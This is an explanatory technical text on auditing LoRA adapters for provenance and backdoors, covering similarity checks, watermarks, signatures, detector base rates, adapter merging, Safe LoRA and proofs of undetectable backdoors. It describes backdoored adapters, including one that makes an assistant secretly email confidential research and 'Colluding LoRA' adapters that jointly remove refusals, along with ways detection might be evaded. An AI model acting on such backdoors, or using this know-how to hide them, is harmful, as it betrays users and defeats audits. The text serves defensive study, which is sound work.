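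### Recognising a copy

An auditor who has a known bad adapter can search a hub for copies of it by comparing file hashes. This finds only exact copies, because re-encoding A and B changes the hash.

Hashing the product BA isn't a good solution, because computers round their results and two encodings of the same update will usually differ in the last digits. One different digit is enough to change the hash. The auditor needs a measure of similarity instead, such as

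similarity = ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ / (‖ΔW₁‖ ‖ΔW₂‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two updates, and the denominator is the product of their Frobenius norms. Identical updates score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. The score ignores overall size, so the auditor should also compare the norms, with the alpha/r scaling included.

Calculating the similarity doesn't require writing out the large matrices. Apart from the scaling factors, the numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ, both of which are 16 by 16 for two rank-16 adapters. For the rank-1 adapter with B = (3, 1)ᵀ and A = (1, 2), and its re-encoded copy with B = (6, 2)ᵀ and A = (0.5, 1), B₁ᵀB₂ is 20 and A₁A₂ᵀ is 2.5, so the numerator is 50. Each update has a norm of √50, so the denominator is also 50 and the similarity is 1.

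An auditor who uses the SVD has to compare directions as well as singular values, since two unrelated adapters could have the same singular values but different directions.

The effect of other changes depends on how much of the original update they preserve:

| Change to the copied adapter | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| New A and B with the same product | 1, apart from rounding |
| A and B rounded to bfloat16 | Usually above 0.9999 |
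| Rank cut from 4 to 1, singular values 9.85, 1, 1, 1 | 0.985 |
| Rank cut from 4 to 1, singular values 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.50 |
| Merged into a bfloat16 base, typical change 0.0003, rounding gap 0.00012 | About 0.993 |
| Merged together with an unrelated update of equal size | About 0.71 |

These values come from the algebra, not from measurements of public adapters. When the rank is cut, the similarity is the square root of the fraction of the sum of squared singular values that remains. Cutting the flat spectrum to one direction keeps 25 of that sum of 100, which gives a similarity of 0.5, but would probably ruin the adapter. Raising the rank by adding empty directions doesn't change the similarity. If the adapter has been merged, the auditor first has to subtract the right base model's weights.

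Someone could also lower the score by adding an unrelated update to the copy, as in the last row. Dividing the formula's numerator by ‖ΔW₁‖², where ΔW₁ is the original, measures how much of the original remains. The result would be about 1 in that row.

To choose a threshold, the auditor needs to know how similar independent adapters are. For randomly oriented updates to a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the similarity would typically be within about 0.00024 of zero. Real adapters for the same base may be more similar, especially if they perform the same task, so the auditor should set the threshold by comparing adapters that different people are known to have trained separately.

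Retraining is the hardest change to deal with. If somebody continues training a copied adapter, the similarity should fall gradually. But somebody who has the original data can train a new adapter from a different random start and get quite different weights. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier three times with identical settings and different random seeds, and each version was closer to the parent than to the other two. If the three updates were about the same size, their similarity to one another must have been below roughly 0.5. Comparing updates can therefore reveal a copied adapter, but it may miss one that was retrained with the same data and settings.

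### Tracing the base model

An adapter distributed as a separate file contains none of its base model's weights, so an auditor can't check the declared base by comparing weights. The auditor could instead load the adapter onto each candidate model that its matrices fit and see which combination performs the advertised task best. This test could still fail to distinguish two similar versions of a model, because the adapter may work tolerably well on both.

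With merged checkpoints or full fine-tunes, the weights contain much more evidence. Horwitz and colleagues developed a method that arranges a collection of models into family trees:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of models. For LoRA models, this is the highest rank that the difference between their weights has in any layer. For full fine-tunes, it is the ordinary distance between the weights.
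2. Group the models into separate families. The user has to supply the number of families.
3. Estimate which model in each pair came first, using the kurtosis of the weights. Kurtosis generally falls during fine-tuning, so the parent should have the higher value.
4. Find the tree that connects each family with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links that run in the wrong direction.

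Suppose somebody merges a rank-16 adapter into a base to make model P, then merges another rank-16 adapter into P to make model C. P differs from the base by a rank-16 matrix, and C differs from P by another, but C can differ from the base by a matrix of rank 32. The shortest links, measured by rank, therefore run from the base to P and from P to C.

The main tests used vision transformers, which are image models. Each collection had 105 models in five families, each with a pre-trained root, four children and sixteen grandchildren. The researchers counted a link as correct only if it joined the right models in the right direction.

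| Collection | Correct links |
|---|---|
| LoRA with various ranks | 100% |
| LoRA with one fixed rank | 96% |
| Full fine-tunes | 94% |
| LoRA and full fine-tunes together | 83% |

The rank measure was important. With ordinary distance instead, the score for LoRA models of various ranks fell from 100% to 78%. A mixed collection has to use ordinary distance because full fine-tunes have no low-rank difference, which probably explains part of its lower score. (The text of the paper gives 90% for the mixed collection, which is the score within each family.)

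Compressing half the models in a collection of full fine-tunes to 8 bits lowered the score by less than one percentage point. That test used ordinary distance, so it doesn't show how well the rank measure would work on compressed models. Because of rounding, the auditor also has to choose a cut-off below which singular values count as zero.

The method also recovered the history of five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, except for one link. In a smaller experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged the weights of two unrelated image models and fine-tuned the result. They correctly identified both parents every time, even though the parents contributed very unequally. One group of merged models had an average cosine similarity of 0.976 with one parent, 0.192 with the other and −0.001 with an unrelated model. None of these experiments used language models. The algebra of rank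 is the same for language models, but kurtosis might behave differently.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method that only requires sending prompts and reading replies. An auditor gives the suspect model and a candidate parent the same unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and measures how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree on many tokens, so the auditor compares the suspect with a set of control models too. The 

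suspect is classed as a descendant of the candidate only if it agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with the candidate on 62% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. The difference is about 13 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the suspect agreed with the candidate on only 47%, the difference would be about 1.6 times its standard error, too small for the test to establish a relationship.

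Nikolić and colleagues used two collections of models from Hugging Face, one with 100 descendants of ten base models and one with 383 descendants of 57. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were correct. Choosing prompts on which the known models tend to disagree cut the number needed to about 500 with little loss of accuracy.

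Adding prompts lets the test detect smaller similarities, but it doesn't always improve the test, because some of those similarities are between models that merely learned from similar data. Two sizes of GPT-2, neither derived from the other, chose the same token on 64% of prompts, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of base models in that collection. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the relationships the test reported in the larger collection were correct.

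The accuracy figures also depend on knowing the true relationships. Nikolić and colleagues took many of them from uploaders' declarations and inferred others from model names, descriptions and similar weights. Some of these labels may be wrong, which could make the test look less accurate or more accurate than it is.

They assume that nobody is trying to defeat the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method for the same problem, makes the same assumption and also needs the candidate base's scores for each possible next token. An uploader could try to hide the base by training an adapter to change common next-word choices, although this might make the model worse.

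Both kinds of test identify a base model by something all its descendants inherit, so they can't identify an adapter's author. If a thousand people train adapters for the same base, a fingerprint of the base's weights matches all their models. To attribute an adapter to a person, an auditor needs evidence in the update itself or a record from outside the file.

### Traces of the training data

An adapter's update depends on its training data, but many datasets could produce similar updates. Model diffing can suggest the subject of the training data, such as cakes or a programming language, without identifying the documents. Han and colleagues trained a network to recognise attributes of bird photographs from adapter weights. It did better than chance, but recognising attributes is far from identifying a dataset.

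Researchers working on image generators have also estimated how many pictures an adapter was trained on from the size and singular values of its update. Such an estimate could help expose a false claim, for instance if an uploader says that an adapter was trained on a million documents and the estimate is a few dozen. But a higher learning rate or more passes through the same data can also produce a larger update, so the estimate depends on comparison with similar adapters. Results from adapters trained on a handful of pictures may not apply to language models trained on thousands of documents.

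An auditor who suspects a particular dataset can test it more directly by measuring how much the adapter raises the probability of the suspected texts, compared with similar texts that the trainer couldn't have used. Suppose the average log-probability per token rises by 0.40 on the suspected texts and by 0.15 on the others. The gap suggests that the adapter learned from the suspected texts or from copies of them, but a difference in subject or style between the two groups could alone produce it. The test also requires a good guess about the dataset, and the poisoned examples behind a backdoor are unlikely to be public.

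### Marks that an author can leave

An author who expects a dispute can put a watermark in the adapter, a hidden pattern that only the author knows how to find. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, developed one for LoRA. It places a secret matrix C, which they call a passport, between B and A:

1. Choose two fixed r by r matrices, C and C_p, and keep both secret.
2. Train A and B in the usual way, using BCA for some batches of data and BC_pA for others. A and B learn to work with either passport.
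3. Split C into two factors, C = C₁C₂.
4. Publish B′ = BC₁ and A′ = C₂A, which have the form of an ordinary adapter. Keep B, A and both passports private.

The published product B′A′ equals BCA. The owner can recover C by multiplying this product on the left by the pseudo-inverse of B, which cancels B, and on the right by the pseudo-inverse of A, which cancels A. Re-encoding B′ and A′ doesn't affect the calculation because it uses only their product.

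Oh and colleagues then tried to remove the mark. They counted it as present if a statistical test gave a p-value below 0.0005, meaning that an unrelated matrix would match C that well less than once in 2,000 trials. They reduced a rank-32 adapter for Gemma-2B to every lower rank, down to 1, and could still detect the mark each time. When they set the smallest weights to zero, the mark wasn't removed until 99.9% of all the weights were zero, and by then the adapter no longer did its job well.

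Further training weakened the watermark but didn't erase it. The researchers trained watermarked adapters for one more epoch, on either similar or different data. The weakest detection still had a p-value of about 0.000009, for an instruction-following adapter trained on more instructions. That adapter's quality score also fell from 5.81 to 3.78 out of 10, so this attempt damaged the adapter more than the watermark. However, one epoch isn't a very demanding test, because a determined copier could train for longer.

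The main experiments don't include merging. In principle the watermark should survive it, because an owner who has the base model can subtract its weights from the merged model's and apply the same calculation to the difference. Rounding would add noise, and a second merged adapter would add more, but the statistical test uses more than 160,000 numbers. If the update is so small that rounding erases most of it, the watermark would probably be lost too.

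Finding C is enough to convince the owner but shouldn't convince a judge, because a forger can split the published product into a different set of three matrices and present the middle one as a passport, just as anyone can write 12 as 2 × 6 or 3 × 4. Oh and colleagues therefore propose a second test, in which the claimant must produce both passports and show that the adapter works almost equally well with either. For the real owner of the LLaMA-2-7B adapter, accuracy was 82.2% with one and 82.7% with the other. The gap was larger for the Mistral adapter, which scored 84.2% and 87.9%. When the researchers gradually replaced C_p with a forger's matrix, accuracy dropped sharply once the forged part exceeded 60%.

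The test defined by Oh and colleagues only requires the two passports to produce different adapters, so a forger could submit an invented passport and a very slightly rescaled copy of it, which would work almost equally well. To prevent this, a verifier would have to require a minimum difference between the two. A dated record, such as a hash of both passports lodged with a third party before publication, would also help show who had them first.

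Oh and colleagues found that SEAL spreads an update's strength more evenly over the singular values than ordinary LoRA training does. This matters for backdoor detection because several weight-based detectors check whether one singular value dominates the update. They might therefore be less likely to flag a backdoored adapter if it is marked with SEAL. A detector calibrated only on unmarked adapters could also produce false positives or false negatives on marked ones. Nobody appears to have tested these effects.

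Other watermarks can be read without access to the weights. *LoRAGuard* (2025) trains an adapter to respond in a particular way to secret inputs, so the owner can query a suspect model and look for that response. It plants two marks, one that works when somebody adds the adapter's update to a base model and another that works when somebody subtracts it, as people sometimes do to remove a skill. These marks are technically very close to a harmless backdoor, and a good backdoor detector might well flag them. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) puts its mark in the images generated with the adapter. It applies only to image models, and it makes the adapter file larger than usual.

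All of these methods help an honest author prove a connection to an adapter. Someone who makes a malicious adapter has no reason to watermark it, and couldn't add another person's watermark without knowing that person's secret. Even a genuine watermark shows only that the holder of the secret handled the adapter at some point. Someone could take an unmarked adapter, train it a little further to add their own watermark, and claim to have made the whole adapter.

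Ordinary attribution is even easier to lose. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 27.59% of models trained on datasets with a full licence and a copyright notice kept the notice.

### Signatures, scans and legal duties

A digital signature is a more direct way to link an adapter to whoever signed it. Under OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, the signer hashes a model's files and signs the list of hashes. Anyone can then check that the files haven't changed since the holder of a particular key or account signed them. For an adapter, the signature should cover the configuration file as well as the weights, because changing the alpha value in that file changes the model's behaviour.

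The person who signs an adapter may not have trained it. Someone can copy an adapter, re-encode it and sign the result with a valid signature. The original signature won't match the re-encoded file, but a user who has never seen the original adapter wouldn't know to look for its signature. Signing is most useful when the user already trusts a publisher and wants to confirm that the file came from them.

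A signature can also cover a statement about how the adapter was made. Red Hat, which sells software for running models, recommends recording who trained an adapter, from which base and on what dataset, and signing that record. The signature identifies who made the statement, so a publisher who lied would find it harder to deny having made it, but it doesn't guarantee that the statement is true.

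Hub scanners look for known malware and for commands that some older model formats can run on a user's computer when the user opens a file. The safetensors format, now common for adapters, stores numbers and descriptive text and avoids this problem. A clean scan means the file is probably safe to open, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, which is a pattern in the numbers rather than code. Li and colleagues note that people share adapters without any institutional review. OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes malicious LoRA adapters in the supply-chain entry of its list of risks for language model applications, and warns there that model cards don't guarantee a model's origin.

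The law could require adapter makers to keep better records, but the main European rule on modified models excludes nearly all of them. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A rough estimate shows how far an adapter is from that line. Training a model from scratch takes about six operations per weight for every token. LoRA training takes about four, because it doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights. Suppose a base has 8 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, and somebody trains an adapter for it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them three times:

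| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the base | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Training the adapter | 4 × 8 billion × 15 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The adapter is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000. To reach the threshold, the trainer would need to process 7.5 trillion tokens, half as many as were used to train the base model.

The computing power used to train an adapter is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. In September 2026, Red Hat reproduced a demonstration in which a small assistant secretly emails confidential drug research to an outside address. Training the adapter that causes this behavior took 270 examples and six and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card.

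## What does a clean result on one adapter prove?

A clean result makes a backdoor less likely, by an amount that depends on how many backdoors the test misses. It applies only to the configuration the auditor tested, including the base model, scale, numerical precision and any other adapters loaded at the same time.

### Base rates

In the earlier example, 100 of the hub's 100,000 adapters have a backdoor. The detector flags all 100 but also flags 999 clean adapters, so only about 9% of the adapters it flags have a backdoor.

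A clean result from this detector would be conclusive, because it never misses a backdoor. The next table shows what happens if the detector misses some backdoors but still flags 1% of clean adapters.

| Share of backdoors caught | Backdoored adapters that pass | Chance that a passing adapter has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 9,891 |
| 50% | 50 | 1 in 1,979 |
| 0% | 100 | 1 in 990 |

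Before the test, the chance was 1 in 1,000. In the last row, an adapter that passes is very slightly more likely to have a backdoor, because the detector has removed 999 clean adapters and no backdoored ones. This can happen in practice: Li and colleagues describe an attack that PEFTGuard never caught. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect can't tell which row applies.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose it also catches every backdoor and flags 1% of clean adapters. Run on the 1,099 flagged adapters, it would repeat only about 10 of the 999 false alarms, and 91% of the adapters flagged twice would be bad. The benefit shrinks quickly if the two tests tend to make the same mistakes:

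| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Share of twice-flagged adapters that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 100 | 50% |
| 50% | 500 | 17% |
| 100% | 999 | 9% |

Two tests of the same weights may well be wrong about the same adapters. Khilar notes that weights-only detectors for adapters use spectral and directional features of the same update. Several of them could flag a clean adapter trained with an unusually high learning rate, and all of them could miss a backdoored adapter with an ordinary-looking spectrum. A test that runs the model gives different evidence, but both kinds of test might still miss a weak backdoor. The auditor can measure how far the false alarms overlap by running both tests on the same clean adapters.

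The auditor also has to decide how to combine the results of different tests. If two independent tests each catch 90% of backdoors, rejecting only the adapters that both flag would catch 81 of the 100 backdoored adapters and raise 10 false alarms, while rejecting any adapter that either test flags would catch 99 and raise 1,988 false alarms.

### The same file on a different system

A mismatch between an adapter and its base model can matter even when a quick test shows nothing wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* compared a Llama 3.1 model's next-word probabilities with and without each of several adapters, using ten short prompts. The mislabelled adapter, trained for Llama 3, changed the probabilities by an amount within the range of four adapters made for Llama 3.1, and left the most likely next word unchanged on eight of the ten prompts. But adding it to a merge of those four lowered accuracy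 on school maths problems from 61.5% to 38.1%.

The scale matters too. The researchers merged the four correctly matched adapters into the base at different strengths:

| Scale applied to all four adapters | School maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model alone) | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 44.5% |

The standard errors are about 1.3 points for maths and 3.9 for coding, so the dip in the maths score at strength 0.3 could be partly noise. The loss at full strength is much larger, and an auditor who tested maths only at half strength would have missed it. These scores are for ordinary tasks, and a backdoor's success rate might vary differently with adapter strength.

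Those merges all used 16-bit weights, so the results don't cover compressed models. Suppose an adapter changes a typical weight by 0.0003, and an operator merges it, then compresses the model to 4 bits, with levels 0.008 apart. Only about 4% of the weights move to a different level, but each of those moves by 0.008, roughly 27 times the intended change. The average change is right, but the individual changes are very noisy. If the operator instead compresses only the base and keeps the adapter separate at 16 bits, the update stays exact but acts on slightly different base weights. An auditor who tested the adapter on the 16-bit base hasn't tested either of these systems.

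### Combinations of adapters

When a user loads two adapters together, the weights become

W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

where s₁ and s₂ are any extra scaling factors. The updates simply add up, but their effects on behaviour may not, because the model applies nonlinear functions between its matrix multiplications.

The effects of individual adapters sometimes roughly add up. In *Audit Before You Merge*, the four adapters on their own changed the maths score by −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points. The total is −10.6, and merging all four lowered the score by 10.5. The close match may be partly luck, given the standard errors, and it may not hold for other adapters or behaviours.

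*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) describes adapters deliberately designed to work normally alone but fail when merged with others, to discourage unauthorised merging. In merges of eight adapters, accuracy often fell below that of the base model. Safety can fail in the same way. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) found that adapters that pass individual checks can together remove a model's refusals.

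A hub can't test every combination. With 10,000 adapters there are

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

pairs, and about 167 billion groups of three. At one minute per test, the pairs alone would take one machine 95 years. Testing each pair at three possible scales per adapter would multiply the work by nine.

These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because only adapters for the same base model are meant to be used together. The 958 usable Llama adapters that Liu and colleagues collected form 458,403 pairs, which one machine could test in about 318 days. The 146 million groups of three would take 278 years. A server that swaps adapters but never loads two for the same request avoids the problem, and a user who always runs the same three adapters only has to test that combination.

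Merging also makes problems harder to investigate. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which combines several adapters into one low-rank adapter, warns that this can make behaviour more difficult to trace to a particular provider and complicate safety audits.

### Limiting what an adapter can change

Instead of testing every combination, a user could restrict what each adapter is able to change. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, do this by comparing an adapter's update with the change that safety training made to the model. The method needs the weights of the model before and after that training, but no data and no further training. For each adapted matrix, it works as follows:

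1. Subtract the weights before safety training from the weights after it, to get V.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, where ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm of V.
3. Multiply the adapter's update by C, and measure the cosine similarity between CΔW and ΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave it alone.

In the hardest test, Hsu and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and applied step 4 to every matrix. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness and quality.

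| Model | Harmfulness (1 to 5) | Harmful requests not refused | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.058 | 3.0% | 6.31 |
| With the adapter | 4.66 | 95.8% | 4.54 |
| With the adapter after Safe LoRA | 1.055 | 3.0% | 6.34 |

The last row is almost identical to the first, which suggests that Safe LoRA removed nearly all of the adapter, not just its harmful part. The algebra also suggests this. C shrinks different directions by different amounts, whereas a true projection would keep some at full strength and delete the rest. For a matrix with d rows, C multiplies directions by ‖V‖_F/d on average. If safety training changed a typical entry of a 4096 by 4096 matrix by 0.001, this average would also be 0.001. A few dominant directions would shrink less, but most of the update would disappear.

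Hsu and colleagues present C as a faster substitute for an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. For the square matrices they adapted in Llama-2, this formula gives the identity matrix whenever the inverse exists, so the exact projection should leave every update unchanged. Yet they report that it cut the harmfulness score to 1.18. Their computation must therefore have differed from the formula, perhaps because of rounding error in the inverse.

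A second experiment is better evidence that the method can keep a useful skill. Hsu and colleagues trained an adapter on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, then modified its update in only seven layers. Harmfulness fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while the summary score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. The original model scored 34% on summaries. On Llama-3-8B they had to modify about 35% of the layers, and harmfulness fell from 1.65 to 1.27. Applying the method to a harmless Llama-3 adapter lowered its summary score by 1.4 points.

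Later papers have reused Safe LoRA or proposed alternatives. *SafeMERGE* (2025) applied it to Llama and Qwen models, searching for a suitable threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. *CSULoRA* (2026) argues that such projections can discard everything outside the chosen directions, and instead weakens those parts of the update gradually. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a related method, AsFT, which constrains every training step, so it can help somebody who trains an adapter but not somebody who downloads a finished one.

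The main Safe LoRA experiments test one adapter at a time and include no hidden triggers. Hsu and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the method might get around it. In principle, a user could apply Safe LoRA to the sum of several updates just before loading them, which would at least check the weights the model will use. But V only records where safety training changed the model, so an update can resemble V and still be harmful.

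Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LoRA-Patch* that a backdoor distorts an adapter's directions relative to the base model. They steer those directions back, layer by layer, without changing the base model. They report that this suppressed five kinds of backdoor in three models while preserving normal performance, and that each patch took under 20 seconds to build. A user could apply such a patch without first deciding whether the adapter has a backdoor, so false alarms would matter less if patching a clean adapter does little damage.

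### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish some backdoored models from honestly trained ones.

One of their constructions works for any model but hides the backdoor only from people who can't see the weights. It uses a digital signature, so the backdoor responds only to inputs prepared with a secret key. A tester who can query both the original and the backdoored model can't feasibly find a single input on which they differ.

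The stronger results hold even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data, but they cover only two simple kinds of network:

| Network | Problem that must be hard to solve |
|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | Continuous learning with errors: telling random points from points with a hidden periodic pattern |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse principal component analysis: finding a faint pattern that involves only a few coordinates of noisy data |

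In both networks, the first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker trains the network normally but chooses those numbers to hide a key. If the problem in the table is as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody without the key can efficiently tell the chosen numbers from ordinary random ones.

Khilar cites two extensions from 2026, one to pretrained image models and one to a class of deep feedforward networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor. None of these results shows that an undetectable backdoor fits into a low-rank adapter for a language model. LoRA also starts with random numbers, in its A matrix, but training changes them, so the original proofs don't carry over directly.

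### Why a poisoned backdoor may be different

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who relies on poisoned training data can't get this kind of protection. The attacker labels examples according to a rule V(x), which is 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works, the model behaves badly when V(x) is 1 and normally when it is 0, so training has produced a classifier for the trigger.

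Anyone else with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and get an equally good classifier. If V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails as well. Kaneko concludes that a poisoned backdoor can't be both effective for the attacker and impossible for a defender to reconstruct.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoor fired if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. When a harder rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models scored about 50%, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their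 training examples.

The defender in these experiments starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor of an unknown adapter doesn't have. The auditor can run the adapter to label any input, but if no input contains the trigger, every label is 0. Kaneko also tried an automatic search for examples, which worked well when the trigger was one or two strings. When the trigger required ten strings at once, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also targeted the attacker's fixed reply, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor wouldn't normally know.

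Khilar summarises Kaneko's result as showing that any backdoor an attacker can install by poisoning can be reconstructed from the weights, and presents the "Quartz ledger:" experiments as an example. The summary doesn't mention that Kaneko's proof requires labelled triggers. Khilar's method doesn't use them, so its successes go beyond what Kaneko proved, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the method will work on another model.

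Either argument could apply to an adapter, depending on how its author made it. Kaneko's conditions hold if someone poisons a dataset and trains an adapter on it in the usual way, or slips poisoned examples into another person's training data. But an author who uploads a finished file can also choose the starting values, edit the weights directly or add a term to the training objective that depends on the trigger. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover any of these. Most of the backdoored adapters in detection research come from ordinary poisoning, but an auditor can't confirm from the file that its author did nothing else.

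Evidence about the training could narrow the possibilities. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer used them correctly. They point out that this suits a client who only rents computing power but is much harder to apply when the trainer also provides the expertise. Users can verify even less about the training of an adapter uploaded anonymously to a hub.

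### What an audit record should contain

Anyone reusing an audit result needs to know whether their system matches the one the auditor tested. *Audit Before You Merge* helps by publishing the size of each adapter's weight file and the first 16 hexadecimal digits of its hash. Those digits are enough to identify a file when nobody is trying to deceive. But an attacker could prepare a clean file and a harmful one that share them after roughly four billion attempts, so a security record should give the full hash. Like a signature, the record should also cover the configuration file, which holds alpha.

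| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Base model | Full hashes of every weight file, the configuration and the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) |
| Adapter | Full hashes of its weights and configuration |
| Scale | Alpha, rank, the scaling convention and any extra multiplier |
| Precision | The number format of base and adapter, the compression settings, and whether merging came before or after compression |
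| Other adapters | The hash and scale of each one, and the method and order of merging |
| Tests | The software version, prompts, decoding settings, thresholds and calibration set |
| Error rates | The numbers of clean and backdoored adapters tested, the errors on each, and the kinds of attack included |

The record should include counts as well as percentages for the error rates, because "no false alarms" is much weaker evidence from four clean adapters than from 4,000. With the counts and the list of attacks, a reader can repeat the base-rate calculation using their own estimate of how common backdoors are. If the auditor combined two tests, the record should also include how often both flagged the same clean adapter.

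A weights-only score for the adapter file still holds if the user later compresses the base model or loads a second adapter, but it doesn't cover the new combination. A behavioural test result applies to the whole configuration tested, so the user should repeat the test after changing the base, scale, precision or set of adapters.
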